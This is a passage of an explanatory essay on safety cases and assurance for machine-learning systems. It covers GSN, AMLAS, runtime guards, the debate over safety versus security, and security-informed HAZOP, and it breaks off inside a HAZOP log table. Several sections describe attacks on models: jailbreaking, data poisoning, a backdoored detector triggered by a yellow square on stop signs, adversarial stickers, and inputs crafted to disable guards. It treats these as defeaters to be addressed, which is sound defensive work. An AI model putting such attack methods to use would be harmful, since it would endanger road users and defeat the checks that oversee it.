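# Safety assurance for AI systems and the place of security in it

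## What is software safety assurance, and how do safety and security differ?

Software safety assurance is the work of showing, with reasons that an outsider can check, that a system controlled by software is acceptably safe to use. It developed in industries where a failure can kill people, such as nuclear power, aviation, railways and medical devices. In these industries, safety means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people, property or the environment. No aircraft is free of all risk, so somebody has to decide how much is tolerable, and engineers then have to argue that the aircraft stays below that level.

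Engineers set out the argument that a system is safe in a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the automotive, healthcare and high-rise building sectors have since adopted them. Engineers are supposed to start the safety case when they start the design, and to keep revising it until the system goes out of service. On this view, an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions its designers made throughout development, and good test flights are only part of the case. Engineers dismiss a safety case that merely rubber-stamps a product as "paper safety".

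Security means protecting a system and its assets against deliberate attack, misuse or unauthorised access. Engineers have traditionally treated it as a separate discipline from safety, but the two definitions overlap, because an attacker who takes over a car's brakes can injure people just as a worn brake can. Much of the confusion in writing about AI comes from people distinguishing safety from security in different ways.

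### The eight steps

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers assure a traditional critical system such as an aircraft's flight controls. It simplifies the process to eight steps and illustrates several with an autopilot whose altitude-hold mode keeps the aircraft level. Such an autopilot might rely on altimeters that can fail.

1. Engineers describe the environment. For an autopilot this includes the rest of the aircraft, its aerodynamics, the weather, the pilots, and the sensors with their various ways and rates of failing.
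2. They write the system requirements, which state what effect the system must have and leave open how. In altitude-hold mode, the autopilot must keep the aircraft within a set band around the chosen altitude.
3. They carry out a hazard analysis, a systematic search for circumstances that could lead to harm. One hazard is a pitch-down that nobody commanded. It could happen if an altimeter read too high and the autopilot descended to correct the error.
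4. They write safety requirements, which constrain the system and set tolerable failure rates. An uncommanded pitch-down might have to be so rare that nobody expects one in the lifetime of all aircraft of that type. No single fault may cause a catastrophe.
5. They validate the requirements by asking whether these deal with every hazard. Suppose the designers add a second altimeter and have the autopilot switch itself off when the two disagree. That creates a new hazard, a crew that has not noticed it is now flying by hand, so the team adds a requirement for an alarm. The loop continues until no new hazards turn up.
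6. They write the system specification, which describes how the system is to work: how often it compares the altimeters, what difference counts as disagreement, when the alarm sounds.
7. Programmers build the system, and verifiers check that the specification and the finished software satisfy the safety requirements.
8. The team writes an assurance case, which argues that the first seven steps, as actually carried out, are enough. An authority uses it to decide whether the aircraft may enter service.

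Validation means checking whether a system would be safe if it met its requirements, and verification means checking whether it does meet them. The steps are not strictly sequential. A programmer who notices a new hazard while writing code reports it to the systems engineers, who may have to reopen the validation.

### Why learned behaviour causes trouble

Bloomfield and Rushby attribute accidents of modern aircraft to failures in requirements validation, which they trace to poor descriptions of the environment, missed hazards and organisational failure. They report that no such accident has come from a failure of verification, even though the methods are elementary: people review the code, test it, and run tools that inspect it for errors, with very little mathematical proof. They give no count of accidents, so this is better read as expert judgement than as a statistic. Their example is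 the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which a flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a wrong reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The people responsible for the requirements had not dealt with the likelihood and dangers of that fault, so checking the code more carefully against its specification would not have helped.

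Machine learning makes specification and verification, which aviation does well, more difficult. A programmer who writes the code to compare altimeter readings can explain why each line is there. If the aircraft also has a neural network that finds the runway in camera images, the engineers can say what they want the network to do, but they cannot write down how it should recognise a runway in every light and weather. That is why they trained it on examples, and it means the specification doesn't describe the mechanism. Verification is also harder, because it depends largely on understanding how the implementation works in every circumstance.

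That leaves testing from the outside, including red-teaming, in which people try to make the system misbehave. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) think such methods give very low confidence. A critical aircraft function, for example, may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. If failures arrive at a constant rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours of testing is e^(−*rT*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a billion, testers need this chance to fall to 0.05 when *r* is one in a billion, which takes about 3/*r*, or three billion, hours without a failure. That is roughly 340,000 years of flying, in conditions that would have to match real service. For conventional software, engineers supplement testing with knowledge of how the program works, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby treat a thorough understanding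 of critical components as a requirement. For learned software, they recommend surrounding the component with simpler checks, which changes what its safety case has to show.

A learned component weakens the strong part of the process without making the requirements easier to get right. With a general-purpose model, which its developer builds for many uses and customers, even the first five steps are difficult because the developer does not know the environment in which the model will be used.

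### Claims, arguments and evidence

The vocabulary of these steps comes from engineering, and AI researchers often use the same words more loosely. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions of its environment. An aircraft's uncommanded pitch-down is a hazard even if it happens at high altitude and hurts no one, because the same movement just after take-off could kill everyone aboard. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) includes the environment in its definition of a hazard, pairing the hazardous state with worst-case conditions. Risk combines the probability of the hazard with the severity of the harm, so a hazard that could cause severe harm can still carry little risk if it is rare enough.

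Under the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, an assurance case supports a top-level claim with systematic argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) adopts that definition for AI. A safety case is an assurance case whose top-level claim is that the system is acceptably safe, while a security case's is that the system is acceptably secure.

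Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which breaks a claim into smaller claims until evidence supports each of them. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) shows a diagram of this kind whose top goal is that a control system is "acceptably safe to operate" in a stated role and context. A small fragment for the altitude-hold mode would have four boxes:

- Goal G1: The altitude-hold mode is acceptably safe to operate.
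- Context C1: The mode runs on one named type of aircraft, with trained pilots.
- Goal G2: No single altimeter fault can cause an uncommanded pitch-down.
- Solution Sn1: Results of tests in which engineers fed false readings to each altimeter in turn.

The arrow from G1 to G2 means that G2 supports G1, and the arrow from G2 to Sn1 means that the test results support G2. C1 sits beside G1 and limits it. A complete case would have a goal like G2 for every hazard found in the analysis. The GSN term for evidence such as test results is "solution", which is a little confusing.

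The goals are the claims, and the argument is the reason for thinking that the lower boxes establish the upper ones. People often leave the argument out. Feakins and colleagues object to a published safety case for an AI model in which the claim that the model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly distinguish what a test measured from what somebody wants to conclude from it. For example, getting from "we ran this kind of test and found no errors" to "the program contains no unreachable code" requires a theory of what that kind of test can detect. They also ask how much the evidence raises one's belief in the claim, and whether it would fit the opposite claim just as well.

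A defeater is a reason that, if true, would make a claim or a step of the argument fail. For example, a blocked air line could give both altimeters the same wrong reading. The comparison would then find no disagreement, and the alarm would not sound. G2 would still be true, since neither altimeter is at fault, but G1 could be false, so the step from G2 to G1 fails. Before the case is finished, the engineers must refute each defeater or knowingly accept the remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, count a case as sound only when its authors have examined the remaining doubts and consciously decided what to do about them. Searching for defeaters guards against confirmation bias, because people who have spent years building a system rarely look for reasons to distrust it.

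A finished safety case should include an estimate of how safe the system is and a separate judgement of how confident the team is in that estimate. For example, a team might estimate one dangerous failure per billion hours with 95% confidence, meaning it expects one in twenty such estimates to be wrong.

Defeaters can also come from attackers. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All anquan Is the Same"), imagines a self-driving car whose safety case claims a remedy for every hazard found in the analysis. An attacker gets past the signature check on software updates and installs one that changes the thresholds of the car's perception system. The claim then fails, even if all the remedies were sound.

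### Three ways to draw the line

People disagreed about what "safety" and "security" mean before modern AI. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared how the power grid, nuclear power and telecommunications sectors define the terms, and found inconsistencies and overlaps. SEMA is named for two distinctions that people tend to conflate: system versus environment, and malicious versus accidental.

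One way to distinguish safety from security is by the direction of harm. Bloomfield and Rushby call it safety when the system may harm its environment, and security when the environment may harm the system. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, defines the terms in nearly the same way and concludes that a team needs hazard analysis as well as threat modelling to learn what harm its model could do to other people. Threat modelling, in which security engineers list who might attack a system and how, is designed to protect the system from its surroundings.

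In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish safety from security by intent. Safety deals with accidents and other unintended harm, and security with deliberate attack. Their example is a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the receiver computes it again to check whether noise has changed the message. This works well against noise, but an attacker can alter the message and attach a new checksum to match. To detect deliberate changes, the sender needs to use a code that depends on a secret key.

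Intent also changes what a designer optimises for, as *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains. To guard against accidents, a designer can look for the design with the least expected harm across situations that occur with fairly stable frequencies. An attacker adapts to the design, so a designer guarding against attack has to look for the one that does best in the worst situation the attacker can create.

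The AI field uses "safety" in a third sense, much broader than the engineer's, to cover harms of almost every kind. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defined AI safety as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, whether "deliberate or accidental", and included psychological, social and economic harms as well as physical ones. It defined AI security more narrowly, as protecting AI systems from malicious actors. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also includes malicious use under safety, as Lin and colleagues point out.

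Three cases show how much depends on the choice.

| Case | By direction of harm | By intent | Umbrella usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor fails and an aircraft pitches down | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Someone alters a road sign so that a self-driving car misreads it and crashes | Security when the sign misleads the car, safety when the car hits someone | Security | Safety, with security as an overlapping label |
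| A user manipulates a chatbot into giving dangerous help | Safety, because the harm falls on others; also security, if the chatbot's safeguards count as something to protect | Security | Safety |

Both tests classify the sensor fault the same way. The direction test splits the road sign case into two stages, a security failure and the safety harm that follows, and Qi and colleagues describe such cases in the same way. The intent test should classify the whole event as a security matter, but Lin and colleagues do not follow this test entirely. When an attacker hijacks a car, they call the hijacking a security breach and the crash a safety failure, as the direction test would.

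The chatbot is the most disputed case. Qi and colleagues report a disagreement over whether anyone should worry about jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safeguards by clever prompting. Critics said that the bomb-making advice of jailbroken models was too naive to be of practical use, so there was little danger to the public. They were judging the harm the advice could do, but from a security point of view the safeguard is a property the system is supposed to have, and an attacker who breaks it has shown a failure even if the advice is useless. Advice that was useless in 2024 is also a poor guide to what later models can offer, which favours studying the safeguard in its own right.

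Another drawback of using intent to separate safety from security is that engineers often cannot observe it. A chemistry student and a poisoner may type the same question, and a vandal may spray-paint a road sign without thinking about passing cars. Motive does not change what happens next, but it greatly affects how often it will happen, because vandals, unlike attackers, do not search for a paint pattern that fools a car's camera.

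These choices affect funding and law. Qi and colleagues note that the US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning-enabled systems explicitly excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while the US defence research agency DARPA funded such work under a separate programme. They also describe how rules could plausibly omit security by accident, if academics ask for "AI safety" rules without saying that they mean to cover attacks and policymakers read the phrase more narrowly. The ambiguity is harder to avoid in Chinese, where *anquan* translates both "safety" and "security". Zhao proposes using *anbao* for security so that engineers can specify which they mean.

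### From Safety Institute to Security Institute

The best-known change of usage came on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, the UK's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government had founded it in November 2023 to evaluate advanced AI models. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would get a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle (2025) gave the same reasons ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee.

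The new name does not match the government's 2023 definition of "AI security", which was protecting AI systems from attackers. Most of the risks on the 2025 list are harms that people might do to others with the help of AI. These would count as safety risks under the 2023 document, or under any classification based on the direction of harm. They count as security risks if classified by intent, or if "security" means national security, which seems to be what the government meant.

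It is less clear how much the institute's work changed. Kyle said it "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But the 2023 plan had listed biased outputs among the things the institute would evaluate, so at least its stated scope shrank. The current mission of the AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, is to give governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", which is broad enough to cover accidents as well as crimes.

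### Is AI safety a branch of safety engineering?

Several engineers think the AI field was wrong to invent its own idea of safety when a tested one was available. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) argues that safety belongs to a whole system, including its operators, its users and the organisation that runs it, and that nobody can establish it by examining a model alone. Even a perfectly reliable model can do harm if a hospital uses it for the wrong patients. Dobbe draws on Nancy Leveson, a founder of system safety, who defines the discipline as managing hazards through analysis, design and management procedures.

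Khlaaf argues that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values and intentions, is not part of safety. Engineers would call alignment a requirement, since it defines what the system is for. Safety concerns the harm that might follow even when the system does exactly what its makers intended. For example, a delivery robot may follow its instructions correctly and still block a wheelchair ramp. Khlaaf thinks that conflating alignment with safety has allowed developers to avoid the harder task of assessing risk.

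Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that developers should work on the safe use of AI instead of pursuing "safe AI". This means treating the learned component as an untrusted black box and putting independent checks around it. Their two-page position paper may understate what training can do. Qi and colleagues observe that alignment training reduces accidental harm from language models, even though attackers can bypass it. A systems engineer could accept that training has this benefit and still insist on independent checks.

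In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini count a research project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whatever its methods. They object to defining the field as safety engineering because, they argue, work would then belong only so far as it applied methods such as identifying hazards and analysing risks. That would exclude theoretical work on why advanced systems with very different goals might all seek resources and power, philosophical work on which values a system should follow, and governance proposals such as licensing models according to the computing power used to train them. They object equally to reserving the term for catastrophes caused by future systems, since that pushes bias, privacy and misinformation to the edge of the field.

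Harding and Kirk-Giannini's objection succeeds against the claim that safety engineering is all there is to AI safety, but it is unclear how many people make that claim. They find it "suggested" in one paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, and grant that some authors only want AI developers to learn from safety engineering. Khlaaf, Bloomfield and Rushby mostly discuss what a developer should have to show before putting a particular system into use. A regulator could require a hazard analysis for a self-driving car without taking a position on whether a paper about machines seeking power counts as AI safety research.

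## How is a safety case for a machine-learning component built?

Engineers of industrial machinery usually decide how carefully to build safety software by assigning it a safety integrity level, or SIL. They rate the risk that a software failure would create, and use a standard such as IEC 61508 to convert the rating into a level from 1 to 4. Tables in the standard list the measures programmers should take at each level. A team that follows the tables doesn't have to argue that the measures are enough, because the committee that wrote the standard has already judged that they are.

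*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* explains why a committee cannot simply add a table for machine learning. The standards set no figure for how much a software measure must reduce the chance of failure, because their probability targets apply only to random hardware faults. A committee would therefore have no benchmark for a new neural network measure. Borrowing the hardware targets would not help either, because machine-learning models fail too often to meet the strictest of them. The target for a SIL 4 function is one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. In 2022, models for common classification tasks got between one in ten and one in a thousand inputs wrong, even after developers had applied many of the usual remedies, so their error rates were 10 to 10,000 times the target.

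The tables also suit simple safety functions, such as a light barrier that shuts down a machine when someone crosses the beam. By contrast, a mobile robot that steers around people has to predict where they will go, and its designers may not have thought of a cyclist crossing the yard.

The proposed alternative is an assurance case for the particular system. The team would have to show that conventional software could not reasonably do the job, that the rest of the system limits the consequences of an error, and that the remaining failure rate is acceptable. Experts who discussed the proposal at a workshop worried that two auditors might judge the same case differently. They also pointed out that few people know both safety engineering and data science, and that checklists can be faster and cheaper. These are real drawbacks, but a checklist is of little use if nobody knows whether its measures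 work.

### The six stages of AMLAS

One method for writing such a case is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) is the first published version. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a detector that finds road signs in images from a self-driving car's camera.

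Each stage comes with an argument pattern, a GSN diagram with blanks. The team fills in its own component, requirements and evidence, and the completed diagrams together form a safety case for the component. Patterns save effort and spread good practice, but a team can reuse an argument for a system it doesn't fit.

| Stage | What the team claims | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets its share of the vehicle's safety requirements in the defined environment | Descriptions of the vehicle, component and environment |
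| 2. Requirements | The measurable model requirements capture what the vehicle needs | Expert review, simulation |
| 3. Data | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model | Data log, checks against data requirements |
| 4. Learning | The team developed the model in a suitable way | Development log, internal tests |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on data its developers never used | Independent tests, mathematical proof where feasible |
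| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its safety requirements inside the vehicle | Checks of the hardware and software, integration tests |

The stages run alongside development, and a failure in one often sends the team back to an earlier one.

### From a missed stop sign to a number

The hazard in the example is a car that drives into a junction because its detector missed a stop sign. In the scoping stage, the engineers work from this hazard towards a requirement for the detector:

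1. They decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver.
2. They divide this by the number of stop signs the car will meet in 1,000 miles, which gives the tolerable chance of missing any one sign.
3. They work out in how many camera frames the detector must find the sign. This depends on the frame rate and on how the car's decision software combines the results.
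4. They work out how far away detection must begin, from the car's top speed and its worst braking on a bad road.

The detector must therefore correctly detect any stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. Paterson and colleagues give no figures for the intermediate steps, so a reader cannot check how they arrived at 95%. They also require that the detector report a non-existent stop sign in less than 1% of frames, because needless stops increase the risk of rear-end collisions. Finally, it must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, so that the car does not obey a sign meant for another road.

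These numbers depend heavily on the software around the detector. At 30 frames a second, a detector that only just met the 1% limit could report a phantom sign about every three seconds, so the decision software has to ignore signs that appear in only a frame or two.

The 95% figure also depends on how testers count misses. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers 80 metres in about six seconds, or 180 frames, and nine misses scattered among them would do no harm. But if testers pool the frames from many signs, a detector could pass while missing one sign in twenty completely. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) suggests that requirements can also limit the number of successive errors, which would rule out such a detector. An attacker would aim for such a run of errors, and a sticker on a sign could cause one because it stays there in every frame.

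A missed hazard would invalidate the scoping claim. AMLAS users assume that the vehicle's safety process has found the right requirements. York's separate guidance for whole systems, SACE, covers that process in eight stages. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* explains that SACE sits above AMLAS.

In the requirements stage, the team turns the vehicle's needs into requirements it can measure on a model. For the sign detector, Paterson and colleagues choose mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1. It combines the share of real signs that the detector finds, the share of its reports that are correct, and how well the box it draws around a sign overlaps the true box. They require the model to score at least 0.90.

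This translation is the weakest step in the example. A detector that found the sign in only 90% of frames and never reported a false one would score 0.90, which satisfies the model requirement but breaks the 95% requirement the team derived it from. Position has a similar problem. Paterson and colleagues want the team to show that a box which fails the overlap test also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. The team needs to show the converse, that every box which breaks the 1.2-metre limit fails the overlap test, because otherwise a detector could score well with signs in the wrong place. Separate thresholds for misses, false reports and position would be easier to defend. Paterson and colleagues warn that one number rarely captures safe performance, and they list the choice of precise metrics among their open questions.

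Another requirement is that the score must hold as conditions vary. The team lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, sign damage and sign obstruction. That makes 1,728 combinations, though some will be impossible in practice. The claim fails if the list omits a condition that matters, such as snow. The team also assumes that the damage comes from wear and weather, not from an attacker who has searched for a mark that causes the model to make an error.

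### Data and training

In the data stage, the team checks four properties. Data are relevant if they resemble what the car will meet, complete if they cover the listed conditions, accurate if the labels are right, and balanced if every class of sign has enough examples. The fictional team has images from Germany for a car that will drive in Britain, so it must remove signs that British roads do not have. It has too many speed-limit signs and discards some. Signs warning of particular wild animals are too rare, so it merges them into one class. It also has too few images of heavy rain, so it adds synthetic ones. The claim could fail if synthetic rain does not affect the detector as real rain does.

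The team trains its labellers and checks a random sample of their work. This can catch careless labelling, but it assumes that nobody has tampered with the data. If an attacker altered 50 images out of 100,000, a random check of 1,000 would miss all of them about 60% of the time, and an inspector who saw one might notice nothing wrong. Tampering with training data so that the model misbehaves is called data poisoning. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety argument templates for the UK's defence science laboratory, list poisoned datasets among the defeaters that a safety case must address. Handing the problem to a security team may not be enough. *FRAME* (2025) argues that ordinary cybersecurity risk frameworks were not designed for attacks on how a model learns and decides.

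In the learning stage, the team records why it chose its type of model, its settings and its training methods. Here it picks YOLO, a widely used object detector. To save computing time, it starts from a network that another team trained for an autonomous truck, and it justifies this by arguing that a truck's camera views similar scenes. The team then trains many candidates, tests them on data set aside for testing, and rejects any that break a safety requirement. From the rest, it picks one that no other candidate beats on both missed signs and false reports.

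The claim would fail if the truck's roads differed in some way that mattered, or if the developers had tuned the model too closely to their own test images. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the truck network or the software libraries. An attacker could have trained the network to ignore any stop sign with a small yellow square on it. Further training might not remove the flaw, and internal tests would reveal it only if a test image happened to contain the square.

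### Verification and deployment

Verifiers use data the developers have never had, since a model can do well on familiar images without having learned anything general. They include many hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. To find out how much fog the detector can tolerate, they add more and more artificial fog to the test images until the score drops below 0.90. In an illustrative graph by Paterson and colleagues, the limit is 0.5 on a fog scale. If normal driving never brings fog that thick, the verifiers can argue that the detector meets the requirement.

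For some models, verifiers can also prove that no fog below a certain level changes the model's answer. The proof applies only to the images they checked, and the methods do not yet scale to the large networks that many companies use. Differences between artificial and real fog would invalidate either kind of evidence.

Attackers can also change what the camera sees. Bloomfield and Rushby describe small images that an attacker can stick on a traffic sign to make a classifier misread it. Even a large set of naturally difficult photographs may contain nothing similar. The verification claim therefore depends on real inputs resembling the test inputs, and measuring resistance to deliberate attack takes different tests.

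In the deployment stage, the team shows that the model still works inside the car. The car's small computer needs a lighter version of the software library, which stores the model's numbers less precisely and may make the detector perform worse. The team therefore repeats the verification tests on the actual hardware. A camera or library that differs from the one they assumed could invalidate the claim.

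Integration tests give evidence only about the copy of the model that the engineers tested, so the argument assumes that every car has the model that passed and that nobody has altered it. A cryptographic signature that the car checks before loading the model would support this assumption. Although the worked example does not do so, a team could add each of these attacks to its safety case as a defeater and answer it with evidence such as signed files or records of who handled the data.

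### Does the evidence add up?

A team can complete all six stages and still not know whether its model is safe enough. Burton argues that safety engineers have described how to structure a safety argument but not how good the evidence must be, and that machine-learning researchers have improved individual metrics without showing that the improvements make a system safe.

Burton's remedy is to trace how a failure comes about. A cause, such as training data with too few people in wheelchairs, leaves the model with an insufficiency. When a person in a wheelchair crosses the road, the insufficiency produces an error, in which the model reports no pedestrian. The error becomes a failure if nothing else in the system corrects it and the car drives on. Each piece of evidence should relate to a particular step in this chain.

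A component is acceptably safe if P(*G* | *A*) ≥ *AC*, where *A* means that an input falls within the stated assumptions, *G* means that the output meets its guarantee, and *AC* is the lowest acceptable probability. Calculating P(*G* | *A*) requires knowing how often every kind of input occurs on real roads, which nobody knows. Testers instead use the failure rate in their samples, which can be badly wrong. Suppose that a detector fails on 20% of foggy images and 0.1% of others. If 1% of the test images are foggy, the measured failure rate is 0.3%. If 10% of the images in real driving are foggy, the true rate is 2.1%, seven times as high. An attacker can also change the mix of inputs deliberately by altering signs.

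Burton therefore combines four kinds of evidence:

- measured failure rates of the whole machine-learning system
- tests of particular weaknesses in the model, such as how its errors cluster
- measures that catch errors while the system is running
- choices during design that prevent weaknesses, such as better training data

Designers can reduce missed pedestrians by balancing the training data, and can catch remaining misses by comparing the camera's results with another sensor's. If the camera model misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the comparison catches 99% of those misses, one pedestrian in 100,000 goes undetected. Burton's example analysis lists no runtime check for one kind of misclassification, so designers have to prevent it in training.

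Even with all this evidence, concluding that the system is safe requires what Burton calls a "leap of faith". The team should make that leap as small as possible, but deciding when it is small enough is a matter of judgement. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) reports that industry had reached no consensus on which methods are sufficient for evaluating a model in a safety-critical role.

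### Letting a simpler system carry the burden

Bloomfield and Rushby would build their independent checks as guards, which watch the learned component while it runs and intervene when something goes wrong. Their clearest example is a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. A neural network can fly it in any way inside the block, because a conventional navigation system checks the drone's position and a conventional guidance system takes over at the boundary. The safety case then depends mostly on software that engineers know how to assure.

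Bloomfield and colleagues divide guards by what they check. An environment guard checks for conditions in which the model is known to do badly, such as darkness. A health guard checks for signs of trouble in the model, for instance by altering the input slightly to see whether the answer changes. A behaviour guard checks that the outputs stay within set limits. In the safety case, the team has to show that the guards detect a problem in time and that the recovery action, such as slowing down, is itself safe. Guards that intervene too often can also be dangerous.

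This works well for the drone because its guard can find the drone's position without machine learning. A self-driving car is harder because its guard usually relies on the same learned perception system as the planner. The guard may check every planned manoeuvre against the laws of physics and the positions of nearby objects, but those positions come from that system. If the system misses a pedestrian, the guard misses them too and approves a manoeuvre that would hit them. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers might verify such a guard's software perfectly and still be unable to assure the car's safety.

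The designers could instead give the guard its own radar and simple software that brakes for any obstacle. This would be easier to assure, but crude. It might brake hard for a cardboard box, and it would not handle every kind of accident. One US study that Bloomfield and Rushby cite sorted accidents into 37 categories, many of which do not involve a collision ahead.

Combining several different perception systems helps less than it would if they failed independently, which sensors rarely do. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each have precision and recall of 0.9, a majority vote raises both to 0.991. But all five may do worse in rain, and all five may miss an object that was missing from their training data. By the same arithmetic, two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together only once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby call this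 reasoning simplistic, because no feasible test could establish that much independence.

Combining different sensors can also create new faults. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and so never correctly predicted her path.

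Bloomfield and Rushby propose defence in depth, which they take from nuclear power. A reactor has a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps it within safe bounds, and a shutdown system that engineers assure to the highest standard. In a car, a second learned system, with different training and preferably different sensors, could watch for danger and change lanes early to avoid the box. The simple emergency brake would remain as the last line of defence. The case for safety depends on the brake, and the second system only has to keep the brake's interventions rare enough to tolerate. A few million miles of driving might support this much more modest claim.

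Shared parts matter even more when someone attacks the system. If the model and the guard use the same camera, one sticker may defeat both. If they use the same software library, one piece of malicious code may do the same. Attackers can also target the guard itself. Bloomfield and colleagues note that someone could craft inputs that make the guard force the vehicle into a degraded mode, putting it out of action without touching its controls. They list a missing or inappropriate threat model as a defeater, but leave it outside the scope of their guard template.

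### Where engineers have used AMLAS, and where it stops

Paterson and colleagues report uses of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace. One team applied the whole method to a wildfire alert system and organised the argument around two hazards, missing a real fire and reporting a false one. Others applied it to an emergency brake for pedestrians and to software that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Clinical use of the cancer software revealed that it could identify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the tissue. Nobody had foreseen this hazard, and the developers had to reopen their hazard analysis. These projects show that teams can follow the method and that it helps them find gaps. Paterson and colleagues do not compare accident rates with and without it, and say they are still evaluating how well it works.

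AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and for models that stop learning before deployment. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to systems that learn by trial and error. Such a system generates its own data as it acts, often in a simulator, so the team has no fixed dataset to inspect. In the data stage, the team instead writes plans for training, testing and verification, and has to justify the simulator. Requirements also have to cover sequences of actions. For example, the paper limits a delivery vehicle to 20 time steps in unsafe zones, which can't be checked from a single steering command. One team had already applied the original AMLAS to a trial-and-error system that recommends drug doses for sepsis.

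A newer kind of driving model takes instructions in ordinary language as well as camera images. A passenger might tell the car to overtake or reverse, which can be safe on an empty road but deadly at a crossing. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) propose two argument patterns for such cars. One supports the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other that it accepts safe ones. Both divide the claim by situation, such as changing lanes or waiting at an intersection. They used the patterns to write part of a safety case for SimLingo, a driving model that runs in a simulator.

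Yu and colleagues assessed risk only for the dangerous instructions and treated the safe ones as free of hazard. But a car that wrongly refuses an instruction to stop could hit someone, so refusals need a risk assessment too. They also leave ambiguous and adversarial instructions to future work, although anyone able to give the car instructions might learn to make a dangerous one sound routine.

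## How can hazard analysis find harm caused by an attacker?

A safety case covers only the hazards and causes that its writers know about. If nobody has thought of an attack, nobody will address it in the argument or test for it. Engineers have long had systematic ways to search for accidental causes of harm, and most methods for finding attacks adapt these.

*Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) explains that hazard analysis can find harm caused by an attacker because a system's hazards stay the same when somebody might attack it, although engineers may have to revise their judgement of how likely each hazard is to cause an accident. A car that brakes needlessly on a motorway is in the same dangerous state whether a fault or an attacker caused it, but an attacker can make a collision more likely by waiting until a lorry is close behind.

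### HAZOP with malicious causes

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team goes through a diagram of the system one connection at a time, applying a list of guidewords, such as "no", "more" or "late", to whatever flows along it. For the link between an altimeter and an autopilot, "no" would mean a missing reading, "more" a reading that is too high, and "late" a reading that arrives after the aircraft has changed height. The team then records the possible causes and consequences of each deviation, the existing safeguards, and what the designers should add.

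In a security-informed HAZOP, security experts join the safety engineers, and the team records malicious acts alongside accidental causes. The team may also add guidewords for security. The security experts can judge whether an attacker could exploit a weakness, and the safety engineers can judge what the system would do next.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (TIGARS), tried this on a self-driving golf cart. The project modified a Yamaha cart to serve as a prototype taxi for private land. A neural network finds people and vehicles in the cart's camera images. Other software combines the results with distances measured from stereo images and by lidar, which uses laser light. A planner sets the speed.

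The team examined three data flows around the learned components, including object detection and the fusion of sensor results. It used the standard guidewords and added malicious acts to the possible causes. It also assumed a highly skilled attacker with expert knowledge of the cart, because once a vehicle is on sale, anyone planning an attack can buy one to study and practise on.

One row of the resulting log reads as follows:

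| Part of the log | Entry |
|---|---|
| Guideword | No action |
| Deviation | No image from the camera |
| Causes | Hardware failure; tampering with the lens |
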